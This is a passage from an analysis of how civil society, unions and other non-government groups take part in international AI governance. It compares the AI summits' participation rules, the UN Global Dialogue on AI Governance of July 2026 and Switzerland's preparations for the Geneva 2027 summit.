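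A smaller membership would not have prevented the worst disagreements either. The memo's list for Track 1 includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which refused to sign the Paris statement, and China, which stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement.

The argument about size concerns the number of governments that have to agree. It is not a reason to exclude outsiders who would speak or comment on a draft but could not block it.

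The International Labour Organization has produced binding law even though it has 187 member states and gives votes to unions and employers. It has adopted more than 190 labour treaties, but each binds only the countries that ratify it, and many countries have not ratified many of them.

### Whether participation improves results

Hickok and colleagues argue that the people most affected by AI must have a part in decisions if governance is to be legitimate and deal with real effects. The fairness argument does not depend on better results. For example, a welfare claimant has a reason to be heard about an automated system even if officials would have designed it equally well without her. The claim that participation also produces better agreements needs evidence, which the article does not provide through a comparison of summits or other forums.

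A pledge on AI at work, which companies could join at the Paris summit, offers limited evidence that outside expertise can reach a summit document. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* reports that the organisation's own guidelines informed the text, and welcomes its explicit protection for people who prepare data for AI systems. But this is the organisation's own account, and its partners include technology companies, so it had better access than most campaign groups.

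The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada began in 2018 and the OECD now hosts, had a steering committee that included people from outside government. In a memo, Velasco and colleagues caution that such a committee can be ineffective if those members are "merely token participants". Velasco was a co-chair of the partnership and a member of its steering committee. The memo gives no example of a decision that the outside members failed to affect, so it is better evidence that insiders recognised the danger than that the arrangement failed.

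Supporters of the rival plans could draw opposite lessons from it. Hickok and her co-authors would presumably give the outside members more power. The memo instead recommends a committee of Track 1 members, which avoids tokenism by excluding civil society members.

The Internet Governance Forum is a UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy together. An expert group recently advised against creating a new track there for governments and preferred a "Government Dialogue" within existing formats, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). The worry was that a separate government meeting might gradually turn the forum into an intergovernmental negotiating body. This supports the criticism of the Oxford plan, because the real decisions tend to move to wherever governments meet alone. But the forum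 has kept everyone together partly because it does not negotiate agreements, so it is weak evidence that mixed tracks could produce one.

### Where a trade union federation would sit

The differences are easier to see with a single organisation, such as the International Trade Union Confederation.

| Design | The federation's place | Highest likely level |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides | None at Bletchley, a speech in Paris | Speaking, with no right to return |
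| Any of the other three country models | None of its own, though a government could bring it in a delegation | Depends on that government |
| Two tracks | No stated place in Track 1, perhaps an invitation to Track 2 | Speaking, perhaps shaping part of the Track 2 agenda |
| Joint committees, as Velasco suggested | A seat, if organisers treat unions as a category or part of civil society | Helping to draft recommendations |
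| Mingled tracks, as Hickok and colleagues propose | A strong claim to a place, but no rule for choosing it over other groups | Helping to draft the text |
| Citizens' Track | None as an organisation, though its members could join local assemblies | Shaping the agenda, if governments accept the conclusions |

Nobody in this dispute has proposed the fifth level, agreeing to the text.

A principled argument for leaving the federation out of Track 1 is that governments can regulate advanced AI and companies can delay a model, while a union can do neither. But someone also has to question the companies' promises, and the companies' employees and customers have more at stake than most of the governments' advisers.

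Observer status would be a modest compromise. The memo already includes it as an option for companies, and a union observer could hear the commitments, object to them and report back to members without blocking an agreement. Some security sessions would still have to be private, which is a reason to close them to all observers, not just those from unions.

The federation would not represent everyone whose work AI changes, since many people who label data or deliver food have no union. The host would also have to decide which union to invite. A summit could adapt the International Labour Organization's rule for this, which requires governments to choose workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative workers' organisations in their country, where such organisations exist.

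## The UN dialogue of July 2026 and plans for Geneva 2027

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a year before the next AI summit is due in the same city. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a written mandate. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, the General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, to carry out a promise governments made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

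According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the resolution set up a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session, and their summary of it is the main output. Because governments do not negotiate the summary, it has less political weight than a negotiated text. The same resolution created a panel of 40 independent scientists who report to each session.

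### How outside groups got in

According to the United Nations registration page, an NGO, university or company that wanted to attend had to upload a signed nomination letter on its letterhead and a copy of each participant's passport or identity card. The page did not list consultative status at the UN, which can take years to obtain, as a requirement. Registration was open until 25 June, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and the organisers considered exceptional late requests case by case.

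Groups could apply but had no right to attend. The organisers reviewed every application, and the registration page gave no criteria for refusing one. Global Partners Digital rated the process "partly open" and warned groups not to assume that a place at one session guaranteed a place at the next.

Nobody could attend in a personal capacity. For example, someone whose benefits an automated system had stopped needed an organisation to nominate them. New Delhi's open registration had been less restrictive for individuals.

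Published attendance figures differ widely. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three academics on an international law blog, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The day after the Dialogue, Tammsaar spoke of 2,200 participants, 1,800 entities and over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The higher figure may include people who registered but did not attend. On Tammsaar's figures, at least 1,400 of the 1,800 entities sent no more than one person. Neither set of figures shows how many participants came from civil society.

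### What they could do there

Outsiders had their best chance to shape the agenda before the meeting began. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN held regional, thematic and online consultations from January and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Civil society sent more of them than any other group, and over half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The organisers also asked how the Dialogue should work, which summit hosts have seldom asked the public.

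In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The organisers included both among the four themes, along with human rights and the effects of AI on society. Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab objected that opportunities and access came before safety and human rights in the programme. That order is closer to the governments' priorities than to the other groups', but it is weak evidence of who influenced the programme.

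The UN invited volunteers from inside and outside government to chair the thematic discussions. It planned to give each theme one chair from government and one from outside it, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. The British government had not published an open call for the chairs from outside government at Bletchley.

Governments still had several plenary segments for their own statements. On the second afternoon, they had a 90-minute segment, followed by a 90-minute plenary shared with other participants. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network with 73 member organisations, gave a keynote in the shared session. According to the text published by APC (2026), he told delegates he felt "a bit uneasy". He said that governments were still working on fair rules for the internet and were already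 under pressure to leap ahead to AI. He also said that the development of AI was not inevitable.

Outside groups could therefore attend, speak and influence the agenda, and a few could help run a discussion. Only the two ambassadors were formally responsible for the summary. No one had to agree to a text, so even governments did not have the fifth level of participation. That made it easier for the UN to treat outsiders almost as equals, because it was not asking governments to share control of an agreement.

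### What participants said afterwards

Co-chair López told participants on 8 July that their involvement "is not an accessory, it is essential", but acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. She urged participants to organise so that these groups would be present next time. That is a lot to ask of groups that may not have the money to come, although her co-chair, Tammsaar, said the organisers had tried to fund travel for some of those who needed it.

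Tammsaar also acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue had been unable to accommodate all the UN's member states. Two days earlier, UN secretary-general António Guterres had said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Every state had the right to take part, but evidently not all did so on equal terms.

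Five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment at the end of July, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. But they found that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented and that groups had few opportunities to deal directly with governments. They asked the UN to:

- help participants from the Global South obtain visas;
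- tell speakers clearly when they were on the list, and make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead;
- let people contribute if they could not attend or did not get the floor;
- build stronger links with the AI summit series.

These are modest requests, and the one about speakers suggests that some groups learned late whether they would speak. At the meeting on 8 July, several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage at all. Participants called some of the consultations "more monologue than dialogue" and asked how the UN selected contributors and used what they sent. They also noted that labour had been missing from the discussions, so the subject on which unions have most to offer was again neglected. The meeting's rules barred attributing remarks, so the organisations' accounts are hard to check.

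Diana Mosquera, who runs Diversa, an Ecuadorian organisation that does research and training on AI, had a better experience. She spoke on an official panel alongside ministers and heads of state. But in *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes*, Mosquera (2026) wrote that the richest exchanges often happened in side events, where people could sit at small tables and look closely at one another's projects. She asked for consultations between the yearly sessions, documents well in advance and money for smaller organisations.

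The governments' speeches help explain why rights groups were dissatisfied. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The post concluded that the subject divides countries and that access to AI technology was a likelier basis for agreement, although a government can care about rights without mentioning them in a short speech. Aneja and Gupta doubted that wider access was always desirable. They also complained that the Dialogue largely left out the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance.

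### How the rules compare with those of the summits

| | UN Dialogue | AI summits up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General Assembly resolution | None beyond the host's decision |
| Governments | All 193 UN member states may take part | The host chooses |
| Outside groups | Any organisation may apply, and the organisers decide | Mostly by invitation until New Delhi, which opened registration to the public but closed one day to people without an invitation |
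| Place in the programme | A shared plenary and joint chairs for thematic discussions | The host decides each time |
| Result | A summary by the co-chairs | A declaration that governments negotiate, sometimes with separate promises by companies |
| Next meeting | New York, May 2027 | Geneva, June 2027 |

The UN's rules are better for a group that no host would think of inviting, because the group knows that there will be another session, what the mandate is and where to apply. But a resolution that calls for "all relevant stakeholders" does not define which ones are relevant, and an organisation that the UN secretariat rejects might find the decision no easier to challenge than the lack of an invitation from the British or French government.

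The Dialogue had less power than the summits. It produced nothing like the promises companies made at Bletchley and Seoul, so outsiders had no comparable agreement to influence. Aneja and Gupta therefore want formal routes for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's conclusions, as well as a move towards obligations for companies and governments. Each change would be worth less without the other, because a union gains little from a guaranteed place in a powerless forum, and stronger rules written without the union might not cover its members' problems.

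Aneja and Gupta also pointed to the absence of the United States, whose companies and policies matter more than most. Within three months, some of the most prominent talks on advanced AI took place elsewhere. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Two days later the American government announced a dialogue on AI with the Chinese government, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No civil society group is known to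 have taken part in any of the three, and none signed the accord. One may have spoken at the Security Council without attracting attention, since the Council sometimes hears from such groups.

### Rösti's statement for the Freedom Online Coalition

In 2026, Switzerland chaired the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. On the first day of the Dialogue, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process on behalf of about 40 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

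He said the UN must lead by example in its own practices, according to Blick's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA 2027 aura lieu à Genève*. He also wanted AI firmly anchored in human rights, and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. On the same occasion, he announced that the Geneva summit would take place on 21 and 22 June 2027.

The coalition's members committed themselves to a principle, but their reported remarks did not include a number of seats, a selection procedure or a duty to respond to contributions. The remarks were also about the UN, which already had a registration process open to NGOs, while the Swiss government had published nothing similar for its own summit. Anyone who wants a place in Geneva can now quote the host's words in a campaign, but those words would not help a group appeal against being left out.

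Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* describes a joint statement from the same week that is easy to confuse with Rösti's. Endorsed by current and former members of the coalition's Advisory Network, the statement called for processes that "centre the voices of those most affected", which is closer to what the critics of Bletchley wanted. It appears to be separate from Rösti's text, so the 41 governments should not automatically get credit for its stronger wording.

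### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

Two Swiss officials described the plans on 8 July, with different emphases. Rémy Friedmann, who advises the foreign ministry on business and human rights, told the civil society meeting that his government wanted to involve stakeholders from the start, work through existing communities and consistently link AI governance with human rights. He also mentioned a commitment to strengthen the Global South's representation.

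Rösti spoke to journalists the same day. Moneycab's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* reported that he planned to invite the leaders of the previous host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours, and mainly AI ministers from other countries. Companies would attend parallel events on the benefits of AI. The report does not mention civil society. Rösti wanted "concrete results", but said he would regret it if the risks of AI dominated the end of the summit. He favoured only "minimal" international governance, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

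The two accounts are compatible, since a government can consult NGOs early and still reserve the main sessions for ministers, roughly as France did. But Rösti's department leads the preparations and Friedmann's assists, so where the accounts differ, Rösti's is probably more reliable.

On 12 August the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, set out the summit's direction under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of the two themes is AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress. The other is the conditions for developing and using AI reliably and responsibly. A rights group could fit its concerns under the second theme, although neither explicitly includes human rights, work or the most advanced models.

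According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Federal Council also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She leads the preparations for the summit and will help define its themes, recruit prominent participants and encourage initiatives that could result from it. She knows how to run an organisation that depends on many governments, and her connections are strongest among scientists. Research bodies have done well at every summit so far, so groups without scientific credentials may have to work harder to get her attention.

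The table separates what the Swiss government has said from what an outside group would need to know.

| Subject | What the government has said | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who will attend | Representatives of governments, international organisations, science, business and civil society | How many from each, who chooses them and how to apply |
| Early involvement | Stakeholders should take part from the outset | Which body they would join and whether they would see a draft text |
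| Access to leaders | Leaders from some countries and ministers from others | Whether civil society can enter their sessions |
| Money | Organising costs of nearly 6 million Swiss francs | Whether any of it will pay for travel or help with visas |
| Sponsors | Their contributions must not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results | Who they are, and whether they will get places or speaking slots |

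Only the condition on sponsors resembles a rule, because it forbids something. It would be hard to enforce without a public list of sponsors and what they received in return. A company could also comply with it and still have more influence than a charity by being invited to more meetings. The other statements are promises or descriptions, and the Swiss government could act consistently with all of them even if it invited only three NGOs.

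As of December 2026, the Swiss government does not seem to have published selection criteria, a registration procedure or a call for session proposals. It is too early to read this as exclusion, since India opened its call for sessions four months before its summit, which for Geneva would mean late February 2027. However, France's working groups met regularly from the summer before its February summit, and a group that hopes to influence the Geneva text, rather than just hold an event there, would need a similar process fairly soon. Small organisations will also have to split their staff time and travel money between the summit and the second UN Dialogue, which takes place in New York in May, a few weeks earlier.
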